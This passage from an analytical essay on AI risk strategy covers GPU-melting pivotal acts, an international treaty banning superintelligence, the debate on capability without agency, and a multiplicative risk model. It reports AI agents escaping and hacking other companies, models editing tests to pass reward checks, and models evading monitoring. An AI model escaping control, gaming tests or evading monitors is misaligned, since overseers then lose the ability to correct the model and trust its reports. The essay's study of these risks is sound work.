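| Alignment solution that everyone adopts | Medium | Beyond today's leading researchers | L3 | Decades of work in a few years | Thousands of copies |

Only the GPU example needs L5. The row for the ban is almost the same as the earlier row for verifying training limits, and the alignment row is close to the one for safety research. The ban and alignment tasks differ from their time-buying versions mainly in how complete the result must be and how long it must last.

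### Melting every GPU

In 2021, Yudkowsky gave Richard Ngo the example of an AI that designs tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt GPUs but nothing else. He used it to show roughly how powerful an AI must be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He later called it a mild overestimate. If the estimate were exact, melting the GPUs would be the least powerful act that works, and he could no longer deny recommending it.

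He wouldn't choose it because the machines would have to work in the open world, among more complications than anyone can foresee, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. It is also far outside what politicians or the public would accept. He thinks any act strong enough would be unacceptable to them, so he uses an example he can disown when people are outraged. He told Ngo he had another act in mind, easier to align but no more acceptable, which he didn't name.

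He thinks engineering has one advantage as a subject, which is that tiny machines are less dangerous for a powerful AI to think about than the subjects alignment involves. To solve alignment, an AI would need to think about how to write AI and, in great detail, about human psychology.

Machines sent to melt the world's GPUs would probably have to act autonomously and on a huge scale. GPUs are in data centres, games consoles, cars and hospital equipment, and nobody could specify in advance what a machine should do everywhere it might find one. Rehearsals wouldn't fill the gaps because, as Yudkowsky points out, people would notice a thousand failed attempts. The machines would also have to reach all those places at about the same time, since owners who heard the news would start hiding their chips. If an operator had to approve each melting, the owners would have time to do so.

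The result has to be nearly complete, and it has to last. If the machines destroyed 99.9 percent of ten million chips, 10,000 would survive. At the rate assumed earlier for the treaty, someone who collected those chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 289 days. The factories could also make more chips, so either the machines would have to keep working for decades or people would have to guard the factories.

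An AI might not have to make decisions in the field. A virus can spread around the world without any intelligence, and a machine that recognised GPUs by their materials might do the same. The AI would then only have to design the machine, and people would decide whether to release it.

Having people approve the AI's plan would offer little protection, because they could hardly judge what they were approving. Yudkowsky argues that any plan beyond human ability relies on things the AI has worked out about the world that people haven't, so nobody could trace all its effects beforehand.

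### Plan, execution and upkeep

The GPU example combines three jobs that different people or systems could do: devising the plan, carrying it out, and keeping its result in place.

| Task | Devising the plan | Carrying it out | Keeping the result in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting all GPUs | An AI far better than human engineers | Machines that act without approval | Machines that stay active, or states that guard chip factories |
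| Permanent ban | People | States | States, perhaps with AI to screen what chips are doing |
| Alignment solution | AI researchers, or people with several decades to spare | Developers | States that inspect developers, or AI systems that defend against unaligned ones |

The melting itself is the only entry that clearly needs a system acting without approval. Alignment research is a doubtful case, because a *complete* solution must still work on much more capable systems, and people can't yet test whether it will.

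*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives MIRI's view of this plan. Early AGI systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be aligned already or do honest work despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

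Developers could adopt a finished solution without any help from AI, but getting all of them to adopt it would be hard. If 20 developers each have a 99 percent chance of applying the method properly in a given year, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all 20 do so every year for ten years is about 13 percent, though not every lapse would be a catastrophe. Developers would also have an incentive to use a method that improved their products. A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* expects this incentive to grow as AI becomes more powerful, though not necessarily enough to make AI safe.

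Somebody would have to stop any developers who still refused. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly argue that a joint international project to build AI safely would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time (*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The alternative is to let aligned AI systems defend the world against unaligned ones, which could require them to act fast without human approval.

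### The case for leaving it to states

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) criticises an argument he has heard from dozens of people. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless someone aligns it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

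Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He rejects the conclusion because a group with AGI doesn't have to use it to shut down anyone else. Long before then, the group will probably have developed other abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help regulate AI.

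He does think humanity should be able to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, for instance with electromagnetic pulses, which do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build that ability themselves. An AI that carried out or even designed such an attack might be misaligned in ways nobody understood.

A company's plan to wreck its rivals' equipment would also do harm even if it were never carried out. Rivals who learned of the plan would race harder, take more risks and fear for their own safety. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and Critch expects those people to end up also distrusting one another.

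His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a hypothetical "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build part of it, so the world wouldn't have to change all at once.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that people couldn't do so much monitoring by hand, so software would have to do it, and a rogue AI could probably hack any software complex enough to recognise it. A third asked whether a system based in the United States would fire at a suspected rogue AI in China. These are strong objections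 to an automatic system, but states can enforce a ban without one.

In MIRI's proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computation it needs. Scher and colleagues believed these measures would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted them at the time, but saw no political will to do so.

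Nothing in the proposal requires an advanced AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains how much governments could do with the means they have. Only a few companies can make AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the key machines. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain. A data centre hidden in a mountain would still need power. Running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20.

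The deadlines in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same website, are long enough for people to make every decision. Countries get 120 days to move their large clusters of chips into declared facilities. A government that another country suspects of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

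If all this fails, the draft allows member states to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy them by military action, normally after trying sanctions and other pressure. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such strikes would destroy AI chips, as in Yudkowsky's example, but at a few known sites and with ordinary weapons.

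States can act this slowly only if they start early. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains an AI that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because governments would then have to control the use of finished models as well as training. They also want it to come before AI can do much of the work of AI research, since such systems could find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. The proposal is therefore weaker than when they wrote it, and a later treaty might need faster and more automatic enforcement.

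### If people can do it, why haven't they?

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued against proposals like these. He said that if saving the world didn't require a superintelligence, people could do it right away, and he knew of no act that would work. Ngo had suggested monitoring AGI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries wouldn't agree to strict enough monitoring, and that any monitoring they did agree to would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the AI wasn't contributing much to this plan and asked why people couldn't carry it out already.

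That argument works well against a laboratory that hopes to stop everyone else by itself, because if it could do so with ordinary means, it wouldn't need to wait for AGI. A treaty is different because it depends on governments' willingness as well as their ability. They could have the inspectors, satellites and bombers for decades without agreeing to use them, so the absence of a ban is poor evidence that a ban needs superintelligence. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that restraint by powerful developers only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide, which is the aim of MIRI's treaty.

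His reply is still a serious forecast about politics. A commenter on Critch's post objected that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that calling something the United Nations' job does little good if you can't persuade the United Nations to care. Another commented that someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while someone who ruled the world would need no special technology. Realistic plans need some technical and some political ability, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. The GPU-melting machines need so much autonomy because they have to succeed without anyone's cooperation.

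Political support grew in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI escaped in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI, amid growing fears of systems escaping human control. That same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

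This is roughly what Critch expected, although the most alarming demonstrations were accidents. Bills and speeches fall far short of a worldwide ban with inspectors, but they suggest that political feasibility can change within a year. So it is risky to rule out a treaty just because countries wouldn't have signed one in 2021.

A small group acting against the world's wishes or without its knowledge would therefore need autonomous action at scale to end the risk, but a plan supported by the most powerful states would not, provided that they act before dangerous models exist and spread.

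### Whether an end is just a long delay

A treaty might not end the risk, however. The draft has no end date, but a country may leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips, and the remaining members could still attack it if it started to build superintelligence. The draft's notes mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which also had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer comply.

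In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, because researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. They guess that a permanent ban would require draconian control over what people think and do, and they wouldn't want one even if it didn't. They hope instead that a ban of a few decades would give biotechnology enough time to produce much more intelligent people, who might end the risk by managing the transition to superintelligence safely on the first try.

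How long a ban could last depends heavily on its research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that 16 chips are only just too few to be dangerous today, and that the computation needed falls by a factor *g* each year. One chip will then be able to do what 16 do now after

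ln 16 / ln *g*

years.

| Yearly factor *g* | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 29 |
| 1.01 | 279 |

With the same inspectors and chip limit, the ban could last a short time or centuries. The table assumes smooth progress, but a single discovery could bring several years' worth at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

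A delay can also last longer than anyone planned. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that ending a long pause could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because developers could immediately use all the computing power that had become available. People who foresaw the jump might keep extending the pause, so a temporary measure could last as long as one meant to be permanent.

Delaying the risk and ending it therefore differ mostly in how long the effect lasts, but they also differ in kind. A ban works only while people enforce it, whereas an alignment method has to be discovered only once. Knowing the method wouldn't be enough to end the risk, though, because people would still have to make sure that everyone used it.

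Two commenters on Raemon's post disagree about what this means for planning. One warns that many helpful-sounding plans don't get the world out of the period of acute risk, even when combined. The other replies that complex systems rarely become safe through one heroic act. For example, a nuclear power plant is safe mainly because it has many layers of defence that stop a failure from spreading.

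Both can be right, since a plan can have several parts and still have to add up to safety.

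## Whether broad ability can come without independent pursuit of goals

Nearly all the jobs described so far could be done with an AI that knows a great deal and does only what people ask. Developers can build one only if a system can be very capable without pursuing goals of its own. If it can't, a developer who trains an AI to be a brilliant treaty analyst will get one that also pursues its own goals, and taking away its permissions won't change that.

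### The 2021 debate

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021. Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. He expected a system trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the mental machinery that people use to act on their goals. His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He also described an agent that reasons well but loses coherence after a few days. It might solve a hard problem but never finish a plan that takes years.

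Yudkowsky replied that people who want an AI to do one thing but not another often don't see how much the two have in common. He gave the example of a system that drives red cars. Developers could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because both take the same skill. He added that the human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. If different tasks share the deepest problem-solving methods in this way, an AI that learns to do great science will also learn much of what it needs to manipulate people.

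Proving theorems and seizing power, though, have less in common than red and blue cars, which differ only in their paint. Ngo argued that evolution had shaped human brains very little for science and a great deal for things like taking over a tribe. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far anyone could push the science without getting the other ability too. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what the two have in common. Ngo later complained that the idea wasn't defined well enough to make predictions, which is fair, since the car comparison doesn't tell a developer which abilities will arrive together.

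Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He wasn't sure developers could get that proof from a "shallow mind" that had memorised a vast number of simple patterns through self-play and could search very deeply, but he didn't rule it out. He denied that getting the proof was much like getting an AI to help solve alignment. Ngo instead had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands only mathematics and some other sciences.

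Ngo also argued that even if very hard problems require goal-seeking minds, there may be a wide range of intelligence between the human level and the level needed to solve them. AIs in that range could help solve alignment before anyone built dangerous ones. Yudkowsky granted that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

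One of Ngo's remarks matters more now than when he made it. He said he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed training on tasks in complex *reinforcement learning* environments before they could reason. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a system for actions or answers that score well.

### Ngo's ladder of tasks

The debate continued in the comments on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), which uses curing cancer as its example of a dangerous task to give an AI. Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks and see whether the argument still worked.

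| Task | Does the argument that it leads to a dangerous agent work? |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Ngo guesses not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
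| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be, and hoped that for at least one pivotal task it would not be very agentic. Several commenters instead described what an extremely powerful agent would do if given the task. One imagined an AI that beats a chess grandmaster by hinting that it knows about his affair, though chess programs have long beaten grandmasters just by playing well. Ngo replied that a highly intelligent and agentic AI would probably misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehavior is very little evidence about the first system that can do the task.

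Ngo described agency as close to having a comparative advantage in tasks like taking over the world. Humans have that advantage, since they came to dominate the planet long before they could solve the Riemann hypothesis. He hoped AI would develop in the opposite order and do groundbreaking science while still relatively bad at seizing power. Another commenter objected that the order in which a species achieves things depends partly on its interests. The same applies to AI, which first gets good at whatever its developers train it to do.

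Another suggestion was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a large company are both hard, but only the company involves thousands of people. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Nobody offered a threshold. One commenter argued that building a product in a crowded industry requires outwitting competitors, and that an AI able to do that is close to realising it could outwit people in general. But human founders also outwit competitors, and very few of them could take over a country.

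### Three results in mathematics

AI reached the third task on Ngo's ladder in November 2026. Two earlier results give some idea of how much independence such work takes.

According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the places where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros covered by the hypothesis are on the line, and in August an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this significant progress on a related problem and stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

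Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) shows how little mathematical help Claude had. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model given separate tasks. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

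Claude had a great deal of autonomy but seemed to show little agency. It had more or less given up until a person told it to continue, whereas a system strongly disposed to pursue a goal wouldn't have needed the encouragement. Claude did volunteer to write up the result, but it also recommended that a human number theorist check it.

In September, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The system proved that they can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours. The agents working on the problem sent one another 2.7 million messages, more than eight every second, so no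 person could have followed the discussion as it happened.

The agents were free to do the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff still made the large decisions. They chose the problems, decided how much computing power to use, and told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a simpler version without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but "under their direction", and adds that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

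The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran four separate machine checks on it and that all finished without errors.

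Alpöge played a much larger part in this result than Sumner did in the August one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then guided it to the right situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude itself proposed some of the most surprising steps.

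| | Zeta-function bound | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | An employee | OpenAI's staff | Alpöge |
| Who found the approach | Claude, building on published work | The agents, with staff passing ideas between groups | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude |
| How long it took | A day and a half for the successful attempt | About 88 hours | About six weeks by Alpöge's timeline |
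| How people know it is right | Lean and human mathematicians | Lean | Lean, with several independent checks |

In all three cases a person set the goal. An agent that lost coherence after a few days, like the one Ngo sketched, might have managed the first two, and in the third Alpöge could provide the continuity. So far, Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis looks right, since the first AI to help prove it didn't need to pursue any goals of its own.

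But a system that has some agency may still do a task that doesn't need it. All of these results came from general models, whose makers also train them to write software and work through long jobs, rather than from the shallow, mathematics-only mind that Yudkowsky had been willing to consider. Nobody has shown that the skills that make a model good at proofs led OpenAI's agents to escape earlier in the year, but the company's training methods produced both. Agency is also hard to see in mathematics, because an agent gains nothing by breaking rules when a program will check every line of its proof.

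Yudkowsky took the November proof as a serious warning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium, when weapons need about 90 percent. In the longer version that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. His comparison is about how far and how soon the methods will spread, and he didn't suggest that Claude had shown goals of its own.

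The hypothesis became famous in this field through an example about goals. Williams recounts that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to help it do so. Claude's proof involved nothing like that. This is mild evidence for Ngo's view, since it shows that a system can do the task without being powerful or single-minded enough to behave that way, but it is poor evidence about what a much more powerful system would do.

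Williams also considers that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, holds a similar view. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says AI couldn't have found the proof without months of expert guidance, and that it relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics. Biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

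Marcus is right that Alpöge mattered and that machine checking is unusually easy in mathematics. His comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and find security flaws, and no expert guided the August result. But if Marcus were right that the ability transfers poorly, this would help Ngo's side of the debate, because skill at mathematics would then bring little skill at seizing power.

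### Why developers build agents anyway

Even if an AI could do a task as a passive adviser, developers may prefer to make it an agent. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool" AI that works like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools.

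One reason to let AI act on its own is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will get more done than a rival that doesn't. By Amdahl's law, this advantage grows as the AI gets faster.

Branwen's other reason is that agents are better even at answering questions. An intelligent system has to choose what to compute next, what data to learn from, when to look something up and which experiment to run. These are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will outperform one that just processes whatever it is given. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within one part in a thousand of the possible range. It needs about 1,000 evenly spaced tests if it has to fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each test based on the previous results, because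 each test can then halve the remaining range (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024).

Claude made many such choices in its work on the zeta function. Its subagents ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, and it had them download 54 papers to make sure the result was new. A model that could only answer one question at a time would have needed a person to request each step.

Still, choosing what to compute is different from pursuing goals in the outside world. A chess program also chooses which moves to examine more closely, but it doesn't pursue goals beyond the game. Branwen's argument shows that agents have an advantage over tools, not that they are required. As Ngo said under Raemon's post, more agentic systems will do a task better, but they may not be necessary to do it very well. A government that needs a good enough treaty analyst could accept a slower one, but a company competing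 for customers will find it harder to accept a slower system.

Turning a tool into an agent is also easy. Someone with a model that only answers questions can write a short program that does the following:

1. It gives the model a goal and a record of everything so far, and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out the answer, for instance by running a command or sending an email.
3. It adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

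The model only answers questions, but the whole system pursues a goal for as long as the program runs. The same kind of program could have replaced Sumner in August, since it can send "keep going" every hour as well as a person can.

The loop provides autonomy and persistence, but it can't make up for poor answers. In 2023, hobbyists built loops such as AutoGPT around GPT-4, and these often got stuck or strayed from the task. Agents became useful when the models inside them improved, partly because developers began to train them on long tasks with reinforcement learning. So a few lines of code can turn a very good question-answerer into a capable agent, though breadth alone doesn't guarantee this. A developer who wants to keep such a model a tool has to control who can run it and what they can connect it to.

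### A system designed only to explain

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, wants to build AI that understands the world but is designed to have no agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part models the world by generating theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Developers wouldn't train the system to please or imitate people, which Bengio and his colleagues regard as ways it could pick up human-like goals.

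A Scientist AI is supposed to keep every theory that fits the data in play, weighted by how probable it is. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is then

P(*y* | *x*, data) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*y* | *x*, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

where the sum runs over the theories *T*. This matters most when the system acts as a guardrail, which is one of its proposed uses. Suppose an AI agent wants to install a change to a power grid. The leading theory, with a probability of 95 percent, gives a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. Another theory, with a probability of 5 percent, gives a 40 percent chance. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Combining the two gives about 2.1 percent, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 1 percent would stop the change.

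A Scientist AI used as a guardrail wouldn't have to compete with agents, which partly answers Branwen. The agent would do the work, and the Scientist AI would only estimate whether each action was safe, which it could do much faster than a human reviewer. But its estimates would have to be good even for actions chosen by a very capable agent, and nobody can list every theory about the world or weigh them all exactly. The design also doesn't prevent someone from building an agent by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then acting on the answers. Yudkowsky might add that a system good enough to find the right theories would need the same deep problem-solving methods that worry him in an agent.

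In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to build the system, with about $30 million in funding. He told *Fortune* in January 2026 that its work had made him considerably more optimistic about finding a technical solution. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, according to *Quanta Magazine*, so LawZero's initial funding would have paid for only a handful of such efforts. The year's three mathematical results came from models that companies had trained in the usual way. They are evidence that AI can do hard science under human direction, but they leave open whether a system without any training to act could keep up.

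### Capping how well models predict

In late 2026, the two leading companies began a discussion that depends on this distinction between understanding and agency. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining is the closest thing to the learning that Ngo hoped would give understanding without much agency.

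Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry should measure progress by how well models predict. The usual measure of prediction is *loss*, the logarithm of *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as about a coin toss. Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

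GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be.

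The limits may arrive soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, down from nearly three years at the old one.

Perplexity and loss are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. If two models each give the correct word a one-in-nine chance, one that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 9, while one that splits it in two has a perplexity of 3 per piece. Each company also measures loss on its own private code. Companies could solve both problems by agreeing on a shared text and measuring loss per word or character.

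Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more basic problem on December 4. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives another of his examples. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks developers could, with almost no effort, make their loss look worse without making the model less capable.

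He also objected that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, even in ways nobody intended. If a coding exercise rewards a model for passing tests and the model can edit the tests, training may teach it to edit them. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company says flawed ones helped cause some of the recent incidents. A cap on pretraining could therefore produce models that understand less at a given level of capability and are more practised at pursuing a score.

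Pachocki had suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a cap on perplexity alone. Kaplan's figures also bear on the 2021 debate. Ngo had said he would be much less optimistic if models needed complex reinforcement learning before they could reason. Models turned out to need it only in part. Pretraining alone gave GPT-3 some ability to reason, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly through a larger pretraining run, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning added 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with almost no change in loss. Yudkowsky had suspected that making GPT-3 bigger would not be enough to turn a future GPT-6 into a true AGI, and developers have since both made their models bigger and trained them to get results.

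Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to agency, but testing for it doesn't show whether a model would use it.

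## Which property makes misalignment dangerous

The ability to evade monitoring does no harm if a model never uses it. Misalignment causes a catastrophe only if a system chooses a harmful course and can carry it out, and people fail to stop it in time.

### A model with three factors

If these three things are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

risk = *c* × *a* × *u*

where *c* is the chance that the system chooses a harmful course, *a* is the chance that it is able to carry it out, and *u* is the chance that it goes uncorrected until too late. The numbers below are only for illustration.

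| Harmful choice (*c*) | Ability (*a*) | No correction (*u*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% |

Raising any one factor from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the risk by 9. Raising all three multiplies it by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729.

This doesn't settle which factor accounts for most of the danger. In the table, raising *c* adds 0.8 percentage points and raising *u* adds 64.8 because *c* rises first and *u* last. In the opposite order, the figures would swap. The factors multiply, so the danger can't be divided among them, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. It makes more sense to ask which factors each property raises and how hard it is to keep that property low.

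| Property | Harmful choice | Ability | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | More harmful options to consider | More routes to a goal | More fields for people to guard |
| Autonomy | Little direct effect | More permissions and tools | Fewer approvals |
| Agency | Goals that nobody approved | Persistence through long plans | Attempts to avoid correction |
| Speed and scale | More occasions to choose badly | More work before a deadline | Less time to notice |

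Skill level mostly raises ability, though a skilled system may also be better at hiding what it does.

The model covers only misalignment. In cases of misuse, a person makes the harmful choice, and the system may work exactly as that person intended. Misuse can do severe harm even when the system has little autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one figure for all AI risk, because that would hide such differences. The paper also treats recovery as a separate step, so a fuller model would include the chance that people can't repair the damage.

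### When the factors are not independent

Suppose half of all AI systems score 0.1 on each of the three factors and the other half score 0.9. Each factor then averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 12.5 percent. The true average risk is 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high, because the systems most likely to choose harm are also the most able to do it and the hardest to stop.

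Dependence can also lower the risk. If the systems that tend to choose harm (*c* = 0.9) are weak and easy to stop (*a* = *u* = 0.1), and the systems that are strong and hard to stop (*a* = *u* = 0.9) rarely choose it (*c* = 0.1), the averages are the same but the true risk is only 4.5 percent.

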